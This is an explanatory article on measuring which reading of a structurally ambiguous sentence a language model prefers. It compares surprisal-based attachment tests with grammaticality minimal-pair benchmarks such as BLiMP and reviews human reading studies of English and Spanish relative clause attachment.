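# Testing Language Models on Ambiguous Sentences Instead of Grammatical Errors

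## Ambiguous sentences, language models and surprisal

The English sentence "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teacher that was divorced" has two structures. In one of them the relative clause "that was divorced" describes the nephew. In the other it describes the teacher, and nothing follows about the nephew's marriage. Brackets show the two groupings:

- [the nephew of the teacher] [that was divorced]
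- the nephew of [the teacher that was divorced]

Linguists call this structural or syntactic ambiguity. The words and their order stay the same, and only the grouping changes. Each grouping, with its meaning, is one reading of the sentence.

The example comes from a 2003 study in which Eva Fernández compared English and Spanish readers. Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, gave sentences built on the same pattern to language models. These models, the systems behind today's chatbots, assign probabilities to the next word of a text. Most tests of their syntactic knowledge pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and check which gets more probability. Here both structures are grammatical, so a tester can ask which one a model favours and whether people favour the same one. Yoo, Kim and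 Song (2025) note in *Multilingual capabilities of GPT* that a sentence of this kind has no correct answer. A tester who wants to call a model's choice good or bad therefore needs an outside standard, which in practice is usually the behaviour of human readers.

The reading in which the relative clause describes the nephew is called high attachment, and the one in which it describes the teacher is called low attachment. English speakers lean towards low attachment and Spanish speakers towards high. The names refer to depth in the tree diagrams that linguists draw, not to word order. "Nephew" sits above "teacher" in the tree because "of the teacher" is part of the nephew's phrase. In the Korean and Japanese versions of "Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony" that Yoo and colleagues discuss, the relative clause comes first, then the actress, then the servant. The servant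 is still the high noun, although it comes last. A crude rule such as "pick the first noun" would therefore produce high attachment in English and low attachment in Korean, while "pick the noun nearest the clause" would produce low attachment in both.

### Ambiguities that last and ambiguities that end

Andrew's sentence is globally ambiguous, meaning that it still has two possible readings at the full stop. A temporary ambiguity affects only the beginning of a sentence, and later words resolve it. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, give the fragment "The audience knew the band ...". "The band" is the object of "knew" if the fragment continues "very well", but the subject of a new clause if it continues "was going to come back on stage". In the second case, "was" is the disambiguating word because it leaves only one possible reading. People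 slow down when the disambiguating word rules out the reading they first preferred. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path effect.

The same construction can be globally or temporarily ambiguous. *Parsers and Grammars*, a tutorial overview of research on sentence processing, contrasts "the maid of the princess who scratched herself", which stays ambiguous, with "the son of the princess who scratched himself", where the pronoun shows that the son did the scratching. If the second phrase ended in "herself", the princess would have done it. Changing one noun can therefore turn a global ambiguity into a temporary one with a known outcome, and experimenters rely on this a great deal.

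Structural ambiguity also differs from ambiguity in a word's meaning. In "She waited by the bank", "bank" may mean the side of a river or a building, but the sentence has the same structure either way. The two kinds of ambiguity sometimes occur together. In "Mary thinks that the pants suit ...", another of Aina and Linzen's fragments, "suit" may be a noun (the pants suit is pretty) or a verb (the pants suit me well), and the structure depends on which it is.

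### What a language model computes

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every string of words from some vocabulary. It typically does so one word at a time. Given "The archer released the", a good model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, with a fair amount on "arrow" and very little on "interview". The probability of the whole sentence is the product of each word's conditional probability given the words before it.

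This is slightly more complicated with modern models, which may split a word into several pieces. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces does not always give the probability of the word. "Compute" is also the beginning of "computer", so the calculation has to include the probability that the word ends after "compute". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) points out that earlier studies of human reading calculated this incorrectly.

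Types of language model differ in which words a probability can depend on and in whether a tester can get the probability at all. A recurrent network such as an LSTM (long short-term memory network) updates a summary of the text at each word, while a left-to-right transformer such as GPT-2 uses all the earlier words directly. Both give the probability of the next word based only on the words before it. A masked model such as BERT is trained to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. An instruction-tuned chat model is usually a left-to-right transformer trained further to follow instructions, and a tester can ask it a question directly.

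Masked models such as BERT are awkward to use in ambiguity tests. Davis and van Schijndel left BERT out partly because they wanted the probability of a word given the preceding words, which BERT is not trained to estimate. In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) instead added a blank to the end of an unfinished sentence and used the guesses of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for that blank. This procedure differs a little from the way RoBERTa was trained. They also warn against treating the probabilities of different language models as interchangeable. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small left-to-right models, correlated at 0.92 in their measurements, even though the two networks built up those probabilities quite differently from layer to layer. That difference matters more for claims about how a network arrives at a reading, but the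 agreement seems more relevant to a test that uses only a model's output.

The first obstacle to testing chat models is getting their probabilities. Some commercial providers release them for only the few most likely word pieces and others release none, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). Testers can ask the model questions instead, but the answers are a different kind of evidence and may not match the probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the difference with "The keys to the cabinet". A tester can compare the probabilities the model gives "is" and "are" after those words, or can quote the words to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. Across six models, all now old, Hu and Levy found that direct probabilities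 generally did as well as the questions or better.

Results from newer models weaken that conclusion but don't overturn it. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether seventeen instruction-tuned models could tell if emphasis falls on the right word for the context, as in "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK". Comparing sentence probabilities beat chance in every model, and worked better than asking the model directly in the small ones. In several of the larger Gemma 4 models, however, asking which of two sentences was better worked far better than comparing their probabilities. Pasternak's explanation is that these models seldom produce emphasis unprompted, which makes their probabilities a less reliable measure. If so, the result may not carry over to relative clauses, which are common in ordinary text. Instruction tuning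 can also alter the probabilities. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that it often made them worse at predicting human reading behaviour.

### Surprisal

Researchers seldom report raw probabilities. They take the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, and call the result surprisal:

surprisal(wₙ) = −log₂ P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, without limit. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals of the words in a sentence add up to the surprisal of the sentence.

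The difference in surprisal between two words depends on the ratio of their probabilities. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, observe that an increase in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0099 should count as much as one from 0.01 to 0.99. Both are changes by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. This is one reason to use language models, since asking people to guess the next word cannot reliably measure probabilities as small as 0.0001. Some authors use natural logarithms instead, which give a word with probability 1/8 a surprisal of about 2.1. The choice never changes which of two words is more surprising, but it changes the size of the gap, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

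Hale proposed surprisal as a measure of the effort a human reader needs to process each word. This work received a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. In *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) treated a recurrent network's surprisal as the counterpart of a person's reading time, which let them test networks with the kinds of experiment that psycholinguists had designed for people.

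### A word's probability as an average over readings

If a sentence so far has several readings, each of them may lead to different expectations about the next word. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give the formula that combines them:

P(next word | context) = Σ P(reading | context) × P(next word | reading, context)

The sum runs over all readings of the context. Each term is the probability the word would have if a given reading were correct, multiplied by the probability of that reading.

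The sentence about Andrew's dinner can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that after "the nephew of the teacher that", the high reading has a weight of 1/4 and the low reading 3/4. Suppose also that under either reading, a verb that agrees with the chosen noun ("was" for a singular, "were" for a plural) has a probability of 1/2, and that making one of the nouns plural doesn't change the weights.

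| Words so far | Readings that allow "was" | Probability of "was" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the nephew of the teacher that | both | 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 bit |
| the nephew of the teachers that | high only | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 3 bits |
| the nephews of the teacher that | low only | 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 | 1.4 bits |

In the fully ambiguous version, the weights cancel out. The surprisal of "was" is 1 bit whether the model puts 1/4 or 9/10 on the high reading, so it carries no information about the preference. The difference between the surprisals in the two plural versions does reflect the preference. It is about 1.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3, which is the ratio of the two weights. Davis and van Schijndel base their measure on this difference, subtracting surprisal in the version that forces low attachment from surprisal in the version that forces high attachment. They take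 a positive result as a preference for low attachment.

But the subtraction recovers the weights only if "was" is equally likely under both readings. Suppose the two readings have equal weights of 1/2, and "was" has a probability of 1/4 after the high reading and 3/4 after the low one. The totals are again 1/8 and 3/8, and the surprisals are again 3 and 1.4 bits, even though this model has no preference between the readings. Using many different nouns reduces the influence of particular words, but it does not help if one reading makes the verb more predictable whatever the nouns are.

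*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) shows that a word's surprisal equals the total shift in belief it causes, as measured by relative entropy (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). This is because when a new word arrives, the structures that cannot contain it are ruled out, and the probability of every remaining structure grows by the same factor, one divided by the word's probability. In the first set of numbers, the 3 bits for "was" consist of 2 bits for abandoning the low reading, as the weight of the high one rises from 1/4 to 1, and 1 bit for the word itself given the high reading. In the rival set, the split is 1 bit and 2 bits, so the total is the same and surprisal alone does not distinguish the two cases.

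Levy described surprisal as a "causal bottleneck", meaning that two models with the same word probabilities make the same predictions about difficulty, whatever hidden structures they use. Levy found this convenient because a theory of human reading could then stay fairly neutral about the details of grammar. But it also makes it harder to tell from surprisal which structure a model has assigned to a sentence.

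An ordinary language model outputs only the total. Timkey and colleagues explain that models such as GPT-2 learn to predict a word from the previous words alone and represent any syntactic structure only implicitly. One exception is the recurrent neural network grammar, which predicts the steps of a syntactic analysis along with the words, so a tester can inspect its weights on different structures. Even then, there are too many possible structures to list, and Timkey and colleagues kept at most the best thousand at each word. For GPT-2, an LSTM or a chat model, a tester has to infer the preference from the model's output. One way is to choose a next word that fits only one reading. Aina and Linzen instead had models complete each ambiguous fragment a hundred times and counted how many completions fit each reading.

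Sometimes the probability of a single word can't show which interpretation a model prefers. In "John infuriated Bill. He ...", the pronoun may refer to either man. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* that both interpretations correspond to the same quantity, the probability of "he" given the context. They therefore used written instructions and questions instead.

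Whatever numbers are used, the formula also assumes that the predictor weighs readings, which a neural network may not do. A network with no grasp of structure could have a recency bias, a tendency to match a verb to the nearest noun. It would assign lower surprisal to "was" after "the nephews of the teacher that" than after "the nephew of the teachers that", and the subtraction above would make it look like a model with a preference for low attachment.

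## What comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences can and cannot show

Researchers worried about recency bias from the start of this kind of testing. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) asked whether a recurrent network could learn that an English verb agrees with its subject rather than with the nearest noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is "keys", but a network that goes by the nearest noun will choose "is". They call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

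An early study tested a language model by giving it the words before the verb and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is". Later studies often apply the same idea to whole sentences. The tester builds minimal pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence that differ only in the feature under test. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and guessing gets 50%.

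Most subject-verb agreement in ordinary text turned out to be easy to predict. Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained a network only to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Its error rate was 0.83%. A second network, which was given only the common nouns of each sentence in order, had an error rate of 4.2%. The gap was much larger when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject. In those sentences the noun-only network made errors 46.4% of the time, compared with at most 6.5% for the network that received every word.

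Linzen and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next word. It made eight times as many errors as the specialised network and did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors. A far larger model from Google, also trained only to predict the next word, chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network enough syntax for agreement.

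About sixteen months later, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) overturned that conclusion. A better-tuned LSTM, tested on the same kind of sentence, came close to the specialised network. Gulordava and colleagues also suspected that a network might succeed through meaning alone. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", for example, it could rely on the fact that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To rule this out, they replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. This gives sentences like "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds ...", where the network must prefer "finds" to "find". In Italian, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on the nonsense, while Italian speakers' accuracy fell from 94.5% to 88.4%. The LSTM's accuracy in English was lower,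 at 81.0% on the original sentences and 74.1% on the nonsense, but these figures rest on only 41 original sentences.

Some of the errors in that study were arguably not errors. One nonsense item in Italian begins "orto di regolamenti davvero", roughly "orchard of rules truly", and the next word is the adjective "pedestrian", which must agree with its noun in number. The test counted only the singular as correct, because the adjective was meant to describe the orchard. Both the network and the Italian speakers preferred the plural, which describes the rules. That structure is also valid, and it is low attachment with an adjective in place of a relative clause. The test therefore recorded an attachment preference as an agreement error.

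### From agreement to benchmarks

In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates instead of searching real text for examples. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences because an error can't always be traced to one word. For example, "Most students have ever lived here" becomes ungrammatical at "ever", which needs a negative word before it, but the correction changes "most" to "no". Their LSTM scored 94% on simple subject-verb agreement and 50% when a relative clause with its own subject separated the subject and verb, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims". People scored 85% on those sentences.

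*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), made the format standard. It has 67 sets of 1,000 generated pairs, covering twelve areas of English grammar from agreement to the placement of words like "ever". GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall and individual human raters 88.6%. A model that saw only five words at a time scored 61.2%, so counting short word sequences does only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

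By 2026, pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were the most common way to evaluate what language models know about syntax, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Researchers are still creating new pairs. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) describes a procedure for building them in many languages from annotated text, and *BLiMP-RO* (2026) covers 50 phenomena in Romanian. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, gathered English BLiMP scores from 25 papers and found, as expected, that larger models and models with more training data tend to score higher. Researchers also use the pairs for other work, such as locating the parts of seven models that respond to syntax (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025).

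Some critics object to the test sentences. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) points out that the agreement tests used a small set of hand-chosen verbs, and shows that models still struggled with agreement on unlikely verbs. Marvin and Linzen had seen signs of this, since their LSTM was always right with "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time with "swims". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety of structure. Better materials can fix these faults, but they can't settle the more basic dispute over whether probability is evidence of grammaticality.

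### Probability is not grammaticality

Evelina Leivada and colleagues have argued that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. They say that if a model's probabilities reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. No such threshold can exist because, as Marvin and Linzen pointed out in 2018, there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, so most of them must have probabilities below any given threshold.

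Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a fuller answer. In their account a sentence's probability has two sources: how likely anyone is to want to express that message, and whether the speaker expresses it according to the rules. Let ε be the small chance of a grammatical slip. After some simplifying assumptions, the two members of a minimal pair come out as

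log P(good sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(bad sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log ε + constant

The message appears in both lines, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves the penalty for the grammatical error. If ε is 1/1000 and the constant is zero, the grammatical sentence is ahead by about 10 bits, however odd its message. The two sentences have to mean nearly the same thing, because otherwise a difference in message can outweigh the difference in grammar. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom talk about more than one moon.

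Hu and colleagues checked these predictions on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B scored the grammatical sentence higher in roughly 80% of the English pairs. When the researchers pooled all the English sentences and ignored the pairing, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length and word frequency. Leivada and colleagues take this kind of overlap in scores as a failure of the models. Hu and colleagues think it should be expected of a system that predicts text, which seems right.

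A model's internal activity may also contain information about grammaticality that its probabilities don't show clearly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the damaged copies using a model's internal activity. On three English benchmarks, including BLiMP, the classifier distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did. It did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it had learned something closer to grammar than to likelihood. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probability did slightly or clearly better than the classifier in all four models they tried.

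So the pairs have proved a fairly good measure of grammaticality, but none of this work shows which reading of an ambiguous sentence a model favours. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sentences often have several meanings, but they treat all the meanings of a sentence as a single "message" to keep the mathematics simple. The classifier that Wang and colleagues trained gives one score per sentence, so even a perfect version would rate "the nephew of the teacher that was divorced" as grammatical without showing whether the model takes the nephew or the teacher to be divorced.

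### What a correct answer leaves open

A sentence is grammatical if it has at least one valid structure. If a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, that shows at most that the model treats the sentence as having some valid structure.

A correct answer often doesn't show how the model reached it, because each pair has only one correct answer and any route to it earns full marks. For example, a model could reject "were" in "the nephew of the teacher that were divorced" because it has worked out both possible structures and found that neither allows a plural verb, or because no plural noun has appeared so far. It would get the same score either way. Marvin and Linzen found a shortcut of this kind in their own data. In one set of pairs, the word "ever" was acceptable in "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" but not when "the" and "no" changed places. A model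 limited to five-word sequences scored 60% on these pairs, although the sequences were too short to connect "no" with "ever". It benefited from word pairs like "that the" being more common than "that no".

Warstadt and colleagues, who introduced BLiMP, similarly advise against drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept from a single set of pairs. In BLiMP's test items on "who", "what" and "that", models more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, and failed when it had a gap it shouldn't have had. Someone who had looked only at the first kind of item would have credited the models with a rule they did not have.

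A BLiMP score is a poor guide to how a model analyzes sentence structure internally. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested 32 models using probes, small classifiers that read syntactic structure off a model's internal activity. How well the probes recovered the structure of the grammatical sentences did not explain how well the models did on BLiMP. The probes may have missed structure that the models use, or the models may pass the test without it.

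Better pairs won't solve the problem of ranking two valid readings of a sentence. Both readings share one string of words and therefore one probability, so there is no pair to compare. Warstadt and colleagues left one rule of English grammar out of BLiMP for this reason. The rule prevents "her" from meaning Lori in "Lori helped her", but the sentence is fine if "her" is somebody else. The rule excludes a reading rather than a string of words, and BLiMP has no way to mark which person a pronoun refers to.

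Davis and van Schijndel complained in 2020 that most of the structures in such tests had "unambiguously ungrammatical counterparts". Kamerath and De Santo make the same complaint in *Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers with RC Attachment Ambiguities* (2025). Much of the effort people put into understanding a sentence goes into choosing among structures that are all grammatical, and most tests of language models leave that choice out. Kamerath and De Santo propose relative clause attachment as the ideal benchmark for comparing models across languages, though "ideal" may be too strong, for reasons discussed below.

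### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how much a grammaticality test can miss. Models A and B are identical except in how they attach relative clauses. After "the nephew of the teacher that", Model A gives a weight of 70% to low attachment, in which the clause describes the teacher, and Model B gives it 30%. Both models give "was" a probability of 0.2 when the clause describes a singular noun and 0.001 when it describes a plural one. For "were", these probabilities are reversed.

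When both nouns are singular, the weights cancel out, and both models give "was" a probability of 0.2 and "were" 0.001. Each model therefore prefers the grammatical verb by a factor of 200, or 7.6 bits. Measuring the size of this preference as well as its direction doesn't distinguish the models, and neither would testing more sentences of this kind.

The models come apart when one noun is plural:

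| Words so far | Noun that "was" can agree with | "was" in model A | "was" in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the nephew of the teacher that | either | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| the nephew of the teachers that | nephew | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| the nephews of the teacher that | teacher | 0.14 | 0.06 |

In the second row, for example, model A's figure is the weight of the high reading (0.3) times 0.2, which is 0.06. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.14 correspond to surprisals of 4.06 and 2.84 bits, so Davis and van Schijndel's measure is +1.22 bits for model A and −1.22 bits for model B.

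A grammaticality test has to discard the ambiguous sentences, which are the informative ones. After "the nephew of the teachers that", both "was" and "were" are grammatical: "was" makes the clause describe the nephew, and "were" makes it describe the teachers. A benchmark like BLiMP can't use this item because each of its pairs needs an ungrammatical sentence.

The scoring methods, however, also work for ambiguous sentences. Warstadt and colleagues distinguish two ways of scoring a single word. In the one-prefix method, the beginning stays the same and the tester compares two words, such as "eats" and "eat" after "The cat". In the two-prefix method, the word stays the same and the beginning changes, as with "eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats". The subtraction above is a two-prefix comparison in which both beginnings are grammatical. Its advantage is that it compares "was" with itself.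 A one-prefix comparison of "was" with "were" would mix the attachment preference with any general bias toward singular verbs, and Marvin and Linzen found such a bias in their LSTM.

### In defence of grammaticality tests

Grammaticality tests are attractive mainly because the tester knows the right answer. "The keys to the cabinet is" is wrong, and a model that prefers it has made a mistake even if people sometimes do the same. Warstadt and colleagues collected 6,700 human judgements only to check their templates, and the majority agreed with the answer key 96.4% of the time. A test of attachment has no answer key, so the model is compared with human preferences instead. Kamerath and De Santo note that these preferences vary between people and between languages, and shift with such things as the main verb of the sentence. A tester could therefore write Romanian grammaticality pairs from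 a grammar book, but would need Romanian readers to find out whether a model's attachment preferences are human-like.

Well-chosen distractor nouns also rule out some shortcuts, which ambiguous sentences can't always do. A model that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun gets every item wrong when that noun differs in number from the subject. Marvin and Linzen tested all four combinations of singular and plural nouns. For sentences like "The author that the minister likes laughs", their LSTM scored 83% when both nouns were singular, 50% when both were plural and 18% when a plural subject had a singular noun after it. The average is about chance, but the differences show that the network leaned towards singular verbs and towards agreement with the nearer noun.

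English attachment items, by contrast, cannot detect a network that simply picks the nearest noun, and recency alone could produce model A's +1.22 bits. Davis and van Schijndel therefore turned to Spanish, whose speakers usually prefer the more distant noun. Attachment can expose a preference that grammaticality tests miss, but it is not an ideal benchmark because it is worse at showing that the preference is related to structure.

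The attachment measure also depends on agreement, which is what the older tests check. Suppose that model A keeps its 70% weight on low attachment but is less accurate about number, giving "was" a probability of 0.2 after a singular noun and 0.1 after a plural one. The two probabilities become 0.13 and 0.17, and the difference shrinks from 1.22 bits to 0.39, even though the preference hasn't changed. A tester who skipped the agreement test would conclude that the model had only a slight preference. It makes sense to run the grammaticality test first and to measure attachment only in models that pass it.

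### Ways to expose a preference

Researchers have four main ways to find out which of two valid readings a model favours. The example uses one of them, which is to measure surprisal at a disambiguating word. Globally ambiguous sentences have no such word, so this method uses temporarily ambiguous sentences as stand-ins.

A forced-choice question leaves the sentence ambiguous. The tester shows a model the sentence about the nephew and the teacher, asks "Who was divorced?" and offers the two nouns as answers. This method suits chat models, although their answers may not match the probabilities they assign.

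Another option is to sample continuations from the model. Futrell and colleagues sampled nine continuations of each fragment from two LSTMs and judged by hand whether they were grammatical. Aina and Linzen later sampled continuations to count how often each reading occurred. After "the nephew of the teachers that", about 70% of model A's continuations that begin with "was" or "were" should begin with "were", compared with about 30% of model B's.

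Finally, a researcher with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe to detect which noun the relative clause belongs to. In principle, this method comes closest to measuring the structure itself, and it doesn't rely on any particular next word. But Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that such probes are more likely to link two words when they are closer together. In the English sentence, this would bias the result towards the teacher.

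## Experiments on how human readers resolve attachment ambiguity

The simplest way to measure human attachment preferences is a questionnaire. People read an ambiguous sentence without time pressure, then choose between the two nouns or fill in the blank in a sentence such as "The ___ was divorced". Their answers show which reading they ended up with, but not whether they had it from the start or chose it when they saw the question.

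Reading times reflect readers' first reactions more closely. In self-paced reading, the sentence begins as a row of dashes. Each key press reveals one word and hides the previous one, and a computer times the presses. In eye tracking, the whole sentence stays on the screen, so people can read normally and look back while a device records where their eyes rest and for how long.

Experimenters then compare sentences whose later words attach the relative clause to the first noun with sentences whose later words attach it to the second. *Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution in L2 Learners* (Dussias, 2003) gives an example in which someone shoots "the daughter of the actor who went to a private clinic", and the next words are "to give birth". A reader who thought the actor went to the clinic has to revise at that point, which takes time. Verb agreement can also settle the attachment, and so can gender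 in Spanish, where "divorciada" describes a woman and "divorciado" a man.

### English and Spanish readers

Fernando Cuetos and Don Mitchell began comparing English and Spanish in 1988. *Recency preference in the human sentence processing mechanism* (Gibson, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 1996) describes their work. British and Spanish readers filled in questionnaires in their own languages about sentences like "The journalist interviewed the daughter of the colonel who had had the accident". The British readers more often said that the colonel had had the accident, while the Spanish readers more often said that the daughter had. Cuetos and Mitchell also ran self-paced reading experiments in Spanish, with an extra phrase that resolved the ambiguity. People read that phrase more slowly when it forced low attachment.

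The evidence for the English half of this result is weaker. Carreiras and Clifton (1993), in *Relative Clause Interpretation Preferences in Spanish and English*, measured reading times in five experiments. Spanish readers were faster when the relative clause had to describe the daughter, whether gender or content forced that reading. The English translations showed no difference, though the English readers this time were American, which may matter. Carreiras and Clifton (1999), in *Another word on parsing relative clauses*, then tracked eye movements and found that Spanish readers were faster with high attachment and English readers with low. They still described the English tendency in the earlier literature as weak and seldom significant.

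Davis and van Schijndel took their human baseline from Eva Fernández's experiments, which used 24 items in each language. The items were translations of one another, half with a singular verb in the relative clause and half with a plural one. Davis and van Schijndel say that English speakers preferred low attachment and Spanish speakers preferred high attachment, and they cite both self-paced reading and comprehension questions as evidence. However, Fernández (2003), in *Bilingual Sentence Processing*, reports that the two languages differed only in a questionnaire with no time limit. In speeded self-paced reading, English and Spanish monolinguals both preferred low attachment. In the questionnaire, preferences shifted towards high attachment, and the Spanish group chose it more often than the English group.

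A Spanish language model could be judged against Fernández's speeded data, which would make low attachment the human-like result, or against the questionnaire, which would make it a failure. Surprisal at "was" seems more like a reading time than a considered answer, so the speeded data may be the better comparison. But choosing reading times as the standard doesn't settle the matter, because those that Carreiras and Clifton collected favour high attachment in Spanish.

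### Explanations of the difference

Before 1988, the leading theory predicted low attachment everywhere. Lyn Frazier had proposed a principle called late closure, under which readers attach each new word to the phrase they are currently working on, because words that don't yet belong to a phrase are hard to keep in memory. Late closure explains why people take "yesterday" in "John said Bill died yesterday" to mean the day Bill died rather than the day John spoke. Gibson and colleagues point out that the Spanish translation of this sentence has the same strong preference, so Spanish readers don't generally avoid low attachment.

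Gibson and colleagues suspected that Spanish readers prefer the most recent noun, but that a second preference hides this. To separate the two preferences, they used phrases with three nouns, such as "the lamps near the painting of the houses that was damaged". Only one noun in each phrase was singular, so the singular verb left only one possible attachment. Twenty-four Spanish speakers read eighteen of these phrases word by word and pressed a "NO" key if the phrase became ungrammatical. They rejected it least often when the verb agreed with the last noun, more often when it agreed with the first, and most often when it agreed with the middle one. A simple preference for distant nouns would have made the first noun easiest and the last hardest, with the middle one in between or level with the last.

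A single preference for near or far nouns cannot explain why readers found the middle noun worst. Gibson and colleagues therefore proposed two preferences. Recency favours the last noun, and "predicate proximity" favours a noun close to the main verb in the tree, and hence the first noun. Their readers came from the Boston academic community, and Dussias found that proficient Spanish-English bilinguals preferred low attachment in both languages. Contact with English may therefore have strengthened the preference for the last noun, but it is harder to see how it could have made the middle noun the worst.

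Carreiras and Clifton instead concluded from their 1993 data that late closure doesn't apply to relative clauses in English or Spanish. Under their "construal" hypothesis, readers first associate the clause loosely with the whole phrase, then use meaning and context to choose a noun. Dussias explains how this could produce a difference between the languages. Someone writing in English who means that the daughter went to the clinic can avoid the ambiguity by writing "the actor's daughter who went to a private clinic". Spanish has no equivalent form. A reader of English who sees "the daughter of the actor who" therefore has some reason to think the writer meant the actor.

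Another possible explanation is that readers choose whichever attachment they have met more often. If so, Kamerath and De Santo think it reasonable to expect language models, which learn from text, to reproduce at least some of the human pattern. Pozniak, Hemforth and colleagues cite counts in English and Spanish text that fit this frequency account and Dutch counts that challenge it. They add that such counts have ignored details known to affect attachment, such as the preposition between the nouns and the length of the clause. Gibson and Schütze (1999), in *Disambiguation Preferences in Noun Phrase Conjunction Do Not Mirror Corpus Frequency*, studied a related ambiguity in which a noun phrase after a conjunction could join any of three earlier ones. People read attachments to the first faster than attachments to the second, although the first was no more common in text. This is evidence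 against a simple frequency account of reading in general, but relative clauses could still behave differently.

A fourth explanation is based on the intonation that people imagine when they read silently. In speech, a pause just before the relative clause favours high attachment. Janet Fodor suggested that readers also try to balance the lengths of phrases. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) summarise her account in *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models*. On this account, a short clause like "who drank" balances "the king", while a long one about lavish court gatherings better balances "the son of the king". Hemforth and colleagues (2015), in *Relative clause attachment in German, English, Spanish and French*, tested the effect of length with pairs such as "who died" and "who tragically died of a stroke". Readers chose high attachment more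 often for the longer clauses in German, English and Spanish. Fodor's account predicts this result, but a written questionnaire can't show where readers imagined a pause, and Hemforth and colleagues mention intonation only as a possible cause.

### Pseudo-relatives

Grillo and Costa (2014) argued in *A novel argument for the universality of parsing principles* that much of the apparent difference between languages comes from a construction that earlier researchers had overlooked. In Italian, "Ho visto Gianni che correva" is word for word "I saw Gianni that ran", but it means "I saw Gianni running". The clause "che correva" describes the event the speaker saw, rather than identifying which Gianni the speaker has in mind. Linguists call this a pseudo-relative, and it looks exactly like a relative clause.

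If "the son of the doctor" replaces "Gianni" and the clause is a pseudo-relative, only the son can be running, because "the doctor" is inside the larger phrase and can't be the subject of the event. This gives the same reading as high attachment, although no relative clause is being attached. Pseudo-relatives can follow verbs of perception like "see" and "hear" but not verbs like "live with". Spanish and Italian have them and English does not. Grillo and Costa proposed that, other things being equal, readers prefer a pseudo-relative whenever the grammar allows one, because it is simpler. They also proposed that readers attach genuine relative clauses low in every language.

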